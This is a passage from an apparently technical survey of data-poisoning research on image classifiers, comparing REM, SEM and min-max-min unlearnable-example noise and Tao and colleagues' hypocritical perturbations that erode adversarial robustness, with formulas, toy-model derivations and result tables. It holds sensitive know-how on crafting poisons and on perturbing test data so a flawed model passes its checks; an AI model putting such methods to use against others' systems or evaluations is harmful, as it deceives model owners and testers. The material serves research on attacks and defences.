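REM uses an attack both while the poisoner adjusts the noise and while the surrogate trains. Fu and colleagues changed the strength of both attacks together and never removed just one, so we can't tell from their results which attack makes the noise survive.

Two groups studied this question, and neither cites the other. Yixin Liu and colleagues proposed stable error-minimizing noise (SEM) in *Stable Unlearnable Example*. Fang, Li and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, called REM's objective inaccurate and proposed a replacement. Both groups concluded that the surrogate matters most, and both got a stronger poison by making the noise without an attack.

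### Removing one attack at a time

Liu and colleagues made noise for CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255 and a crafting radius of 4/255, then trained the victim with a budget of 4/255. They ran REM once with only the attack on the noise and once with only the attack on the surrogate. The table also includes Fu and colleagues' result with neither attack. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger poison. Training on clean data gives 89.51%.

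| | Noise made under attack | Noise made without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained under attack | 46.72 (REM) | 37.90 |
| Surrogate trained without attack | 88.28 | 89.15 |

If the surrogate is trained normally, the poison has almost no effect, whether or not the noise is attacked. Adversarially training the surrogate lowers the victim's accuracy by 42 points in the left column and 51 in the right. When the surrogate is adversarially trained, attacking the noise weakens the poison by about nine points.

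The nine-point difference is less certain than the rest, and chance could explain part of it, because REM's result in this setting varied by about six points between random seeds in the repeats by Fang and colleagues. REM is also very sensitive to which attack the poisoner uses. When Liu and colleagues replaced PGD in REM with a single-step attack, accuracy fell from 48.16% to 40.95%. With a version of PGD that maximizes the change in the model's prediction, it fell to 33.19%, within four points of SEM. With a version that tunes its own step size, it rose to 80.87%, and the poison had little effect. An attack on the noise therefore does not always weaken the poison.

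### Stable error-minimizing noise

Liu and colleagues suspected that noise made under PGD adapts too closely to one kind of perturbation. In a two-dimensional projection, the perturbations that PGD found during crafting looked much alike, while those that the noise met during a victim's training were more varied. SEM therefore replaces the attack on the noise with a random perturbation r, whose entries come from a uniform distribution U between −ε_c and ε_c. The noise steps of the two methods are

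$$\text{REM:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c} \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+v),\,y\big)\Big],$$

$$\text{SEM:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T,\; r\sim U(-\epsilon_c,\,\epsilon_c)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+r),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The surrogate step is the same in both. It holds the noise fixed and trains the surrogate adversarially on the poisoned images:

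$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c} \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+v),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In the ablation, the random perturbations lowered the victim's accuracy from 37.90% to 30.26%. They also required almost no computation. Liu and colleagues report that making the noise took 5.78 hours instead of 22.6 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and 1.33 hours instead of 5.2 on the ImageNet subset.

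The poisoner still has to guess the victim's training radius. When the victim trains at 4/255, its accuracy under SEM is 31.92% with a crafting radius of 4/255, 62.09% with 3/255, 35.63% with 2/255 and 67.52% with 1/255. Liu and colleagues write that protection drops "slightly" when the radii do not match, but accuracy is at least 30 points higher with 3/255 and 1/255 than with the matched radius. They do not explain why 3/255 protects so much less than 2/255.

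### A correlation that is hard to interpret

Liu and colleagues also tried to measure the robustness of the surrogate and of the noise separately. They ran REM and saved both at various points in training. To score a saved surrogate, they kept its weights fixed, made new noise for it, and measured the loss under attack. To score saved noise, they kept the noise fixed and trained a new model on it under attack:

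$$\mathcal{R}_\theta = -\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c}\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+v),\,y\big), \qquad \mathcal{R}_\delta = -\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c}\,\min_{\theta}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+v),\,y\big).$$

A higher score means a lower loss under attack. They compared the scores with the protection each checkpoint gave, defined as one minus the victim's clean accuracy. Protection had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the surrogate's robustness and −0.59 with the noise's robustness. Rank correlations had the same signs.

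The negative correlation is surprising because Fu and colleagues designed REM on the assumption that noise protects better if it keeps the loss low under attack. Liu and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that noise hardened against PGD becomes unstable. However, all the checkpoints come from REM's training procedure, so both scores may just change as training progresses. The noise's score also varied little, from about −1.80 to −1.65.

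More seriously, *Stable Unlearnable Example* contradicts itself about which score is which. Its pseudocode for the surrogate's robustness keeps the noise fixed and trains a new model, which matches the paper's definition of the noise's robustness. The pseudocode for the noise's robustness likewise matches the definition of the surrogate's. The figure caption swaps the names too. If Liu and colleagues computed the scores as the pseudocode describes, the strong positive correlation belongs to the noise and the finding reverses. The ablation does not depend on these scores, so it is much better evidence that the surrogate is important.

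### The min-max-min objective

In the published version of their paper, Fang and colleagues describe REM's surrogate as non-robust. They read the REM formula as using the attack only to make the noise, followed by ordinary training of the surrogate. In the supplement, they note that REM's code attacks the images once more before updating the surrogate. When they tested the formula as they read it, without that extra attack, the victim reached 88.70% accuracy at a training budget of 4/255, compared with 48.16% with REM's code.

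Liu and colleagues ran essentially the same ablation and got 88.28%, so two groups found that REM fails without an adversarially trained surrogate. The claim that REM's paper and code disagree is weaker. Fu and colleagues include the extra attack in their published pseudocode, and their formula implies it, because minimizing the loss after an attack means updating the weights on attacked images. Fang and colleagues themselves list REM among the methods with robust surrogates elsewhere in their paper.

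They also argue that earlier objectives based on entangled features cannot protect classification data, because those objectives constrain only the features. They object, too, that REM's surrogate becomes fairly accurate on clean images while it trains, although by the original definition, a model trained on unlearnable examples should do no better than random guessing on clean data.

Their replacement has two stages. The poisoner makes ordinary error-minimizing noise for the current surrogate, with no attack:

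$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The poisoner then trains the surrogate adversarially on the poisoned images, with an added penalty on its predictions for the clean ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\|v_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*+v_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f_\theta(x_i)[k]-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2\Big].$$

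K is the number of classes and f_θ(x)[k] is the probability the surrogate gives class k. Fang and colleagues call the penalty the average randomness constraint. It is zero when the surrogate gives every class the same probability on a clean image. They chose squared error because Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the distance between distributions, can grow without limit when a probability approaches zero.

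The penalty is small. It cannot exceed 0.09 with ten classes or 0.0099 with a hundred, whereas a model that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. The penalty may still matter late in training, when the other term is close to zero. Fang and colleagues credit it with significant improvements but do not report results for their method without it.

Liu and colleagues ran nearly that experiment when they tested a version of REM that attacks only the surrogate. It has the same two stages as the min-max-min method but no penalty, and it gave 37.90%. The min-max-min method gave between 22.15% and 27.71% over three seeds. The penalty could explain the difference, but so could other details of the two implementations. For example, Fang and colleagues' pseudocode leaves out the random crops and flips that REM needs.

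### Who moves last

In the min-max-min algorithm, the poisoner finishes the noise before any attack takes place. If the three problems were strictly nested, as the name suggests, the noise would respond to the attack. The table compares the methods by what happens while the poisoner makes the noise and what the surrogate then trains on.

| Method | Who moves last in the noise step | What the noise step simulates | What the surrogate step simulates |
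|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | The poisoner | A victim that uses the images as released | Ordinary training on poisoned data |
| REM (min-min-max) | The attacker, who responds to the noise | A victim that finds the worst perturbation | Adversarial training on poisoned data |
| SEM | Chance, which does not respond to the noise | A victim that perturbs images at random | Adversarial training on poisoned data |
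| Min-max-min | The poisoner | A victim that uses the images as released | Adversarial training on poisoned data, by a model that should know nothing about clean images |

In the surrogate step, the three later methods all let the attacker respond to finished noise. A real victim's training has the same order.

### How far accuracy falls

The next table gives the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 victims at a poison budget of 8/255. All three poisons use a crafting radius of 4/255. The REM figures are the original ones from Fu and colleagues, the SEM figures are averages over three seeds, and the min-max-min figures come from a single seed.

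| Training budget | CIFAR-10, REM | CIFAR-10, SEM | CIFAR-10, min-max-min | CIFAR-100, REM | CIFAR-100, SEM | CIFAR-100, min-max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 27.09 | 10.52 | 12.71 | 10.14 | 7.27 | 3.27 |
| 1/255 | 28.21 | 12.16 | 14.71 | 11.99 | 10.07 | 7.79 |
| 2/255 | 30.69 | 21.68 | 15.38 | 14.15 | 10.95 | 7.73 |
| 3/255 | 35.80 | 23.43 | 15.51 | 17.74 | 12.04 | 9.91 |
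| 4/255 | 48.16 | 31.92 | 23.12 | 27.10 | 19.77 | 23.00 |

Both successors, SEM and min-max-min, beat REM in every row. Min-max-min is stronger than SEM in most rows, though not at the largest budget on CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet subset, a victim trained at 4/255 reaches 41.66% accuracy with REM, 37.82% with SEM and 31.64% with min-max-min, compared with 66.62% on clean data. The main table in *Stable Unlearnable Example* shows lower accuracy for SEM on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 3/255 (11.49% and 20.91%) because its crafting radius matches each training budget, which assumes the poisoner knows the budget in advance.

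The advantage also depends on the networks involved. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, min-max-min noise lowers the average accuracy of five victims on CIFAR-10 to 34.26%, compared with 56.96% for REM. Nearly all of that advantage disappears with a ResNet-50 surrogate, where the averages are 49.41% and 51.61%. Fang and colleagues summarize the CIFAR-10 gains as roughly 7 to 25 points, which leaves out the ResNet-50 result and slightly overstates the largest gain, about 23 points. DenseNet-121 is still hard to poison, with 77.85% accuracy under SEM and 72.42% under min-max-min when ResNet-18 is the surrogate. SEM barely changes VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is 57.11% compared with 57.14% on clean data.

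Neither method works well when only part of the data is poisoned. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a training budget of 4/255, the victim reaches 85.19% accuracy under SEM and 84.84% under min-max-min. Training on the clean fifth alone gives 79.41%, so the victim still gains from the protected images.

Liu and colleagues also tested photographs of faces, which are closer to what people would want to protect. They used ten classes from the FaceScrub data set, with 1,020 training images and 180 test images. At a training budget of 4/255, accuracy was 50.56% on clean data, 19.72% with ordinary error-minimizing noise, 11.48% with REM and 11.11% with SEM. Guessing would give about 10%. The test set is too small to separate SEM from REM, and even the older error-minimizing noise works fairly well here.

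### Why a robust surrogate might help

Liu and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues that the surrogate needs adversarial training and that the poisoner should not run PGD against the noise while making it. But Liu's group treats REM's surrogate as robust and keeps its training step unchanged, while Fang's group calls it non-robust and adds a penalty.

The two groups also explain the result differently. Liu and colleagues rely on measurements and offer little theory about the surrogate, since their hypothesis about instability concerns the noise. Fang and colleagues argue that adversarial training extracts robust features, so noise made with a robust model can resist it. Huang and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2021, and Tao and colleagues used a slightly robust surrogate to make their hypocritical perturbations.

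The randomness constraint makes this explanation harder to accept if "robust features" means the real features of cats and trucks. The constraint discourages the surrogate from recognizing anything in clean images, so the robust patterns it uses should come mostly from the noise. A simpler explanation that fits both sets of experiments is that a surrogate trained under attack ignores patterns that a perturbation of 4/255 can erase, so noise lowers its loss only if it survives such a perturbation. The noise itself would then be robust, but because of the surrogate it was made for. Neither group tested this directly.

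### Training budgets above half the poison budget

Neither paper tests a training budget above half the poison budget. Fang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both stop at 4/255 for noise of 8/255. Liu and colleagues also test noise of 16/255 with training budgets up to 8/255, where SEM lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy to 31.57%, compared with 36.37% for REM and 84.79% for clean data. Liu and colleagues justify the limit with a version of Tao and colleagues' bound, but it applies only once the training budget reaches the poison budget, so it does not cover the untested range between half the poison budget and all of it.

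Comparisons from 2026 cover that range and show weaker poisoning at the halfway point. *DiffUE* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 64.64% for REM and 46.85% for SEM at a training budget of 4/255. SEM is still clearly stronger than REM, but the model trained on SEM data is 15 points more accurate than in the original experiment.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) tests REM against larger training budgets. At 4/255, the poison lowers accuracy from 86.41% to 42.84%. At 8/255, the victim reaches 82.67% on REM data and 80.59% on clean data, so the poison no longer lowers accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that SEM, like REM, stops working once the training budget exceeds half the poison budget. SEM's better noise step therefore makes the poison stronger within the range that Fu and colleagues tested, but does not extend that range. Zhu and colleagues did not include min-max-min noise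 in this comparison, so it does not show whether that noise fails at the same point.

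## How can a poison raise clean accuracy and still destroy robustness?

REM and its successors attack clean accuracy, but REM and SEM stop working as the victim's training budget approaches the poison budget. In 2022, Tao and colleagues attacked robust accuracy instead, using a poison budget no larger than the training budget. Adversarial training on their data produces a model that is more accurate on clean images than one trained on unpoisoned data, but small perturbations at test time fool the poisoned model much more often.

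### The stability attack

Tao and colleagues call this kind of poisoning a stability attack. Let θ(δ) stand for the weights that the victim ends up with after training on the poisoned data. An attack on clean accuracy tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),\,y\big)\Big],$$

while a stability attack tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x+v),\,y\big)\Big].$$

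In both cases (x, y) is a clean test example. The inner maximization in the stability attack represents someone who perturbs the test image by up to ε after training is over. If the victim uses adversarial training, the weights come from

$$\theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|v_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_t} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+v_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The problem therefore has three radii: the poison budget ε_p, the training budget ε_t and the test-time radius ε. People usually set the training budget equal to the radius they want to withstand at test time, and Tao and colleagues give the poisoner the same radius. The rest of this section uses ε for all three.

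A test-time attacker can leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Any poison that ruins clean accuracy, as REM does, therefore ruins robust accuracy too. But a poison can also remove robustness without reducing clean accuracy.

Victims who use standard training have no robustness to lose. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 classifies about 94% of clean test images correctly, but none after a PGD attack at 8/255. Stability attacks therefore target people who use adversarial training, who accept more computation and lower clean accuracy in exchange for robustness.

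Tao and colleagues suggest that an organization might use such a poison when it releases internal data for peer assessment but does not want competitors to build a robust model from it. This motive is plausible, but it differs from the original motive for unlearnable examples. Someone who wants to keep their face out of a recognition system gains nothing from a poison that makes the system better at recognizing ordinary photographs.

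*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training (2024)* later defines a stability attack by the same aim but uses the name more broadly. It applies the name to the poison described here and also to error-minimizing noise, REM, Fowl and colleagues' poison, and random noise shared by a whole class. Most of these others were designed to lower clean accuracy, so readers can't tell from the label alone how much robustness a poison removes.

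### Where hypocritical perturbations come from

The poison that Tao and colleagues used began as a way to cheat on a test. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, considered someone who wants a bad model to pass its final checks before deployment. This person slightly perturbs the images used for the checks, so that the model gets them right. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, a hypocritical example is an image x′ such that

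$$f(x) \neq y, \qquad f(x') = y, \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon.$$

A hypocritical example is an input altered to turn a model's wrong prediction into a correct one, the reverse of an adversarial example. Tao and colleagues imagine an attacker who dresses as a road cleaner and alters the stop signs along a route where self-driving cars take their licensing test. The cars pass the test but then fail on other roads, where the signs are unaltered.

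Hypocritical examples are easy to make by running PGD to lower the loss instead of raising it, as Huang and colleagues did to make their noise. Perturbations with a radius of 8/255 raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on random labels from 9.8% to 100%, and that of a small untrained network with random weights from 8.56% to 99.56%. Adversarial training helped only somewhat. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on clean data got 84.08% of clean images right and 96.92% of the helpfully perturbed ones, so the perturbations hid about four fifths of its mistakes.

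Tao and colleagues also mention the common criticism that the victim of an availability poison will notice the damage when checking the model's accuracy. They point out that hypocritical perturbations of the test data could hide the damage. A stability attack can avoid detection without any changes to the test data if the victim checks only clean accuracy.

In 2021, Tao and colleagues moved the perturbation into the training set. The poisoner trains a surrogate f_c beforehand, freezes it, and solves

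$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \ell\big(f_c(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

for every training image. This is a hypocritical perturbation in the sense used from here on. The formula looks like the one for error-minimizing noise, but Huang and colleagues' surrogate trains on the noisy images while the noise develops, so the two can settle on a pattern that has little to do with real cats or trucks. A surrogate trained on clean images has learned features that real images contain, and the perturbation strengthens those.

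The 2021 paper used this poison to attack ordinary training, and it was the weakest of the six poisons tested. Tao and colleagues counted the high clean accuracy after adversarial training as a success for the defence.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

To explain what had gone wrong, Tao and colleagues returned to the kind of toy model they had used a year earlier. The label y is again +1 or −1, and each input has one strong coordinate and d weak ones, all independent:

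$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\,\sigma^2), \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,\sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \eta \ll 1.$$

The strong coordinate x₁ is the robust feature. The weak coordinates are non-robust because a perturbation larger than η can reverse what each indicates about the label.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum. On clean data, the best possible classifier uses the means as weights, (1, η, …, η). Tao and colleagues call this the natural classifier and compare it with a robust classifier that uses only x₁, with weights (1, 0, …, 0).

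In this model, the hypocritical perturbation has a simple exact form. Take the natural classifier as the surrogate, with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The loss falls as y w·x grows, so the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the full budget towards the label:

$$\delta^* = y\,\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(w) = (y\epsilon,\dots,y\epsilon).$$

The means of the training data rise from 1 to 1 + ε and from η to η + ε, which makes the data look easier for a victim to classify. An adversarial perturbation, of the kind Fowl and colleagues use as a poison, instead lowers the means to 1 − ε and η − ε.

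### What adversarial training subtracts

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization of adversarial training has an exact solution too. With a budget b, the worst perturbation moves each coordinate by b against its weight, which gives

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le b} \; y\,w\cdot(x+v) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;-\; b\sum_i |w_i|.$$

If every weight is positive, this equals the sum of wᵢ(y xᵢ − b). Training against the attacker is therefore the same as ordinary training on data whose means are all smaller by b. If the training data have means m₁, m₂ and so on, the accuracy under attack is

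$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i - b\sum_i |w_i|}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weights that make this as large as possible are proportional to

$$w_i \;\propto\; \mathrm{sign}(m_i)\cdot\max\big(|m_i|-b,\;0\big).$$

Adversarial training thus shrinks each mean towards zero by b, and drops any coordinate whose mean reaches zero. The same happens to a mean that has been pushed past zero, so that it points to the wrong class.

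The table applies this rule to the three training sets with b = ε. The numbers in brackets use η = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

| Training data | Mean of the strong coordinate | Mean of each weak coordinate | Strong weight after shrinking | Weak weight after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 (1.0) | η (0.1) | 1 − ε (0.8) | 0 if ε ≥ η (0) |
| Shifted against the label | 1 − ε (0.8) | η − ε (−0.1) | 1 − 2ε (0.6) | 0 if ε ≥ η/2 (0) |
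| Shifted towards the label | 1 + ε (1.2) | η + ε (0.3) | 1 (1.0) | η (0.1) |

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so clean data and data shifted against the label both lead to the robust classifier. Tao and colleagues prove this for the shifted data in their Theorem 1, which requires η/2 ≤ ε < 1/2. Above the upper limit, the strong coordinate would disappear as well. They conclude that adversarial perturbations are harmless to robustness in this model.

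By Theorem 2, adversarial training on data shifted towards the label produces the natural classifier, which is the one ordinary training on clean data would produce. The poison adds ε to every mean and adversarial training subtracts it again, so the victim does the extra work of adversarial training but in effect trains on clean data in the ordinary way.

Theorem 2 holds for any ε, but the poison does the most harm when ε is larger than η, because a test-time attacker can then reverse the weak coordinates. If ε is smaller, the weak coordinates remain useful under attack, but the poison still reduces robustness somewhat because the victim gives them more weight than adversarial training on clean data would. Tao and colleagues point out that the natural classifier can withstand perturbations of up to about η. This led them to try slightly robust surrogates instead of ordinary ones in their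 image experiments. A crafting radius of a quarter of the poison budget worked best.

### The numbers

Set η = 0.1, ε = 0.2, σ = 1/3 and d = 300. The robust classifier uses only x₁, whose mean is 1 on clean data and 0.8 after the worst perturbation:

$$\text{clean: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{1/3}\right)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%, \qquad \text{robust: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-0.2}{1/3}\right)=\Phi(2.4)\approx 99.2\%.$$

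For the natural classifier, the strong coordinate contributes 1 to the average score and each weak one contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the total is 1 + 300 × 0.01 = 4. The standard deviation of the score is σ times the length of the weight vector, or (1/3) × √(1 + 300 × 0.01) = 2/3. This gives

$$\text{clean: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{2/3}\right)=\Phi(6)\approx 99.9999999\%.$$

The test-time attacker can subtract 0.2 times the sum of the weights, which is 0.2 × (1 + 300 × 0.1) = 6.2. The average score falls from 4 to −2.2, and

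$$\text{robust: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{4-6.2}{2/3}\right)=\Phi(-3.3)\approx 0.05\%.$$

Tao and colleagues give a slightly looser bound, because in their formula the attacker perturbs only the weak coordinates. The average score is then −2, and robust accuracy is at most Φ(−3), or about 0.13%.

On clean data, the poisoned victim's classifier makes about one error in a billion, compared with more than one in a thousand for the robust classifier. Under attack, the poisoned victim's classifier is wrong almost every time. Each weak coordinate has little effect on its own, but the attacker can reverse all 300 at once. The damage is smaller with fewer weak coordinates. The next table changes only d.

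| Weak coordinates | Clean accuracy after hypocritical poisoning | Robust accuracy after hypocritical poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 99.92% | 97.7% |
| 30 | 99.97% | 90.6% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 33.6% |
| 300 | over 99.99% | 0.05% |

The row with no weak coordinates shows the robust classifier. Each additional weak coordinate improves clean accuracy and makes the classifier easier to attack. Whether hypocritical poisons seriously damage image classifiers therefore depends on how much of the useful information in images is similarly weak, which only experiments can determine.

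A victim who validates on held-out poisoned data will not see the problem, even by measuring robust accuracy. On that data, the natural classifier is right under attack with probability Φ(6), and the robust classifier with probability only Φ(3), so by this measure training has picked the better classifier. In the toy model, then, helpful perturbations of the test data can make a bad model look robust, which Tao and colleagues had left as an open question in their work on false friends.

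There is some evidence of the same effect in neural networks. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* reports experiments on CIFAR-10 in which both the training and test sets were poisoned, with a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255. Effective stability attacks shrank the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data. People usually read a small gap as a sign that a model has generalized well.

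### Why the bound on clean accuracy still holds

The stability attack does not violate the bound that Tao and colleagues proved in 2021, by which the adversarial loss on the poisoned data limits the clean loss. In the toy model, it even turns the inequality into an equation. For any linear classifier with positive weights,

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f,\mathcal{D}_{\text{hyp}}) = R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D}),$$

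where D_hyp is the hypocritically shifted data. When the victim minimizes the left side, the clean loss on the right side falls by exactly as much. This is why clean accuracy comes out so well. The victim gets everything the bound promises, but the bound promises nothing about perturbed test data.

For an example with label +1, a single weak coordinate has a mean of 0.3 in the poisoned data and 0.1 in the clean data. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 covers shifts of the poisoned mean to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, which just includes the clean value. At test time, an attacker can shift the mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which is outside the range covered in training and makes the coordinate point to the wrong class.

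This failure already occurs in the toy model from 2021. Tao and colleagues reported only clean accuracy for it, so the data shifted towards the label seemed to be the easier case for the defence. Those data are the harder case when measured by robust accuracy. For their example with 10,000 weak coordinates, the formula above gives a robust accuracy of 48.9% after adversarial training on data shifted towards the label, compared with 83.6% after adversarial training on data shifted against it.

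### What the toy model leaves out

Tao and colleagues prove their theorems only for linear classifiers, because they consider the non-linear case very difficult. Results on Gaussian data suggest that a neural network would not resist the poison either, even though it can represent far more complicated rules. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport (2019)* proves that linear classifiers are optimal against an attacker when the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and opposite means, as they are in all three training sets in the table. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model (2021)* likewise describes linear classifiers as optimal in many such cases, for several ways of measuring the perturbation. A more flexible model therefore could not achieve higher accuracy under attack on the poisoned data, so adversarial training would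 not push it to avoid the weak coordinates.

The choice of norm matters more. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification (2020)* derives the best robust classifier for the same kind of data when the attacker's budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The attack then shrinks the whole mean vector by one factor instead of subtracting the same amount from every coordinate, so the ratio between strong and weak weights stays the same. With equally common classes, the best robust classifier is therefore also the best ordinary one. A hypocritical perturbation limited in the same way would only lengthen the mean vector, which also leaves that ratio unchanged. The argument for Theorem 2 therefore depends on the maximum norm and does not carry over to Euclidean perturbations in this model, although they might still reduce robustness on images for other reasons.

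The toy model also assumes that the coordinates are independent and that every weak one is equally weak, which is why the simple rule of subtracting b from each mean works. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and a feature is usually a pattern spread over many pixels. Features also vary in robustness, so training with a given budget will remove some completely and weaken others. The poisoner in the toy model knows the best classifier exactly, but in practice has to approximate it with a surrogate network. The theorems also assume that the victim finds the exact minimum of the expected loss, which ignores the limits of a finite training set and the difficulty of training a deep network.

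Finally, the attack assumes that the poisoner alters every training example. Tao and colleagues defend this as realistic for an organization that releases its own data, and as a useful worst case, but list relaxing it as future work. The toy model is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose one example in a hundred stays clean and the other numbers match the worked example. The natural classifier gets nearly all of those clean examples wrong under attack, so its accuracy during adversarial training falls to about 99.0%. The robust classifier scores about 99.86% on the same mixture. The best linear classifier for this mixture gives the weak coordinates a weight of about 0.006 instead of 0.1, and its robust accuracy on clean test data is about 97%. Keeping one per cent of the data clean would undo most of the damage in the toy model, whereas image classifiers need a much larger share.

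## How much robustness do such poisons remove in practice?

Hypocritical perturbations do far less damage on photographs than in the toy model, but they still reduce the victim's robust accuracy by about a quarter. Tao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with the poison budget, the training budget and the test-time radius all set to 8/255. Compared with adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10, the same training on poisoned CIFAR-10 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 35.44%.

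### Hypocritical perturbations on CIFAR-10

To make the poison, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on clean images for ten epochs (passes through the training set), with a crafting radius of 2/255. They then froze the surrogate and ran 100 steps of PGD on every training image to lower its loss. The victim trained for 100 epochs with random crops and flips. The 1,000 training images held out to determine when to stop were presumably poisoned too, so no clean data informed that decision.

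The comparison includes four older poisons, whose inventors had not measured robust accuracy. DeepConfuse generates noise for each image with a neural network. NTGA uses a surrogate based on neural tangent kernels, which approximate very wide networks. The other two are Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise and Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing noise. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over three runs, and the PGD attack takes 20 steps.

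| Poison | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| DeepConfuse | 81.25 | 48.25 | 44.79 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 83.67 | 50.74 | 47.25 |
| NTGA | 82.99 | 49.17 | 45.36 |
| Error-maximizing noise | 77.35 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |

The older poisons lower accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 2.2 points, while hypocritical perturbations lower it by 11.6 points. AutoAttack makes the model trained on clean data misclassify 43% of the test images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. For the model trained on hypocritically perturbed data, the figure is 60%.

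The toy model predicted a much larger fall in robust accuracy, from 99.2% to 0.05%. Ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 leaves a model with 0% robust accuracy at this radius, so adversarial training on the poisoned images still gives the victim about three quarters of the robustness it would have had without the poison.

The poison is a poor choice against victims who use ordinary training. It lowers their clean accuracy from 94.23% to 75.92%, while the four older poisons lower it to between 8.60% and 22.72%.

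### Other data sets and networks

Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100, and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). They also used the same surrogate to make adversarial perturbations, which raise its loss instead of lowering it. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Data set | Clean data | Adversarial perturbations | Hypocritical perturbations |
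|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95 / 50.50 | 87.50 / 42.48 | 96.06 / 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 / 24.30 | 52.14 / 22.71 | 62.22 / 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 / 18.54 | 49.52 / 16.83 | 55.92 / 12.53 |

Hypocritical perturbations raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy on all three datasets. Robust accuracy falls by only about six points each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where it was already low. Across the three datasets, the relative loss ranges from 23% on CIFAR-100 to 32% on Tiny-ImageNet.

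The poison also transfers well to architectures other than the surrogate's. Tao and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18 surrogate, trained five other architectures on the poisoned data, and measured their robustness with 20-step PGD.

| Victim | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
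| VGG-16 | 77.15 | 87.20 | 47.37 | 34.34 |
| GoogLeNet | 83.03 | 87.61 | 50.67 | 37.03 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.08 | 88.04 | 49.92 | 37.58 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.83 | 87.04 | 48.51 | 35.58 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 85.81 | 89.14 | 53.91 | 41.07 |

Robust accuracy drops by 12 to 14 points for every network, close to the 13 points for ResNet-18 itself. This includes DenseNet-121, which is hard to poison with REM, SEM or min-max-min noise. One possible reason is that hypocritical perturbations strengthen features of real images, which different networks tend to share, while the other poisons rely more on patterns that exist only in the noise.

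### Why a slightly robust surrogate works best

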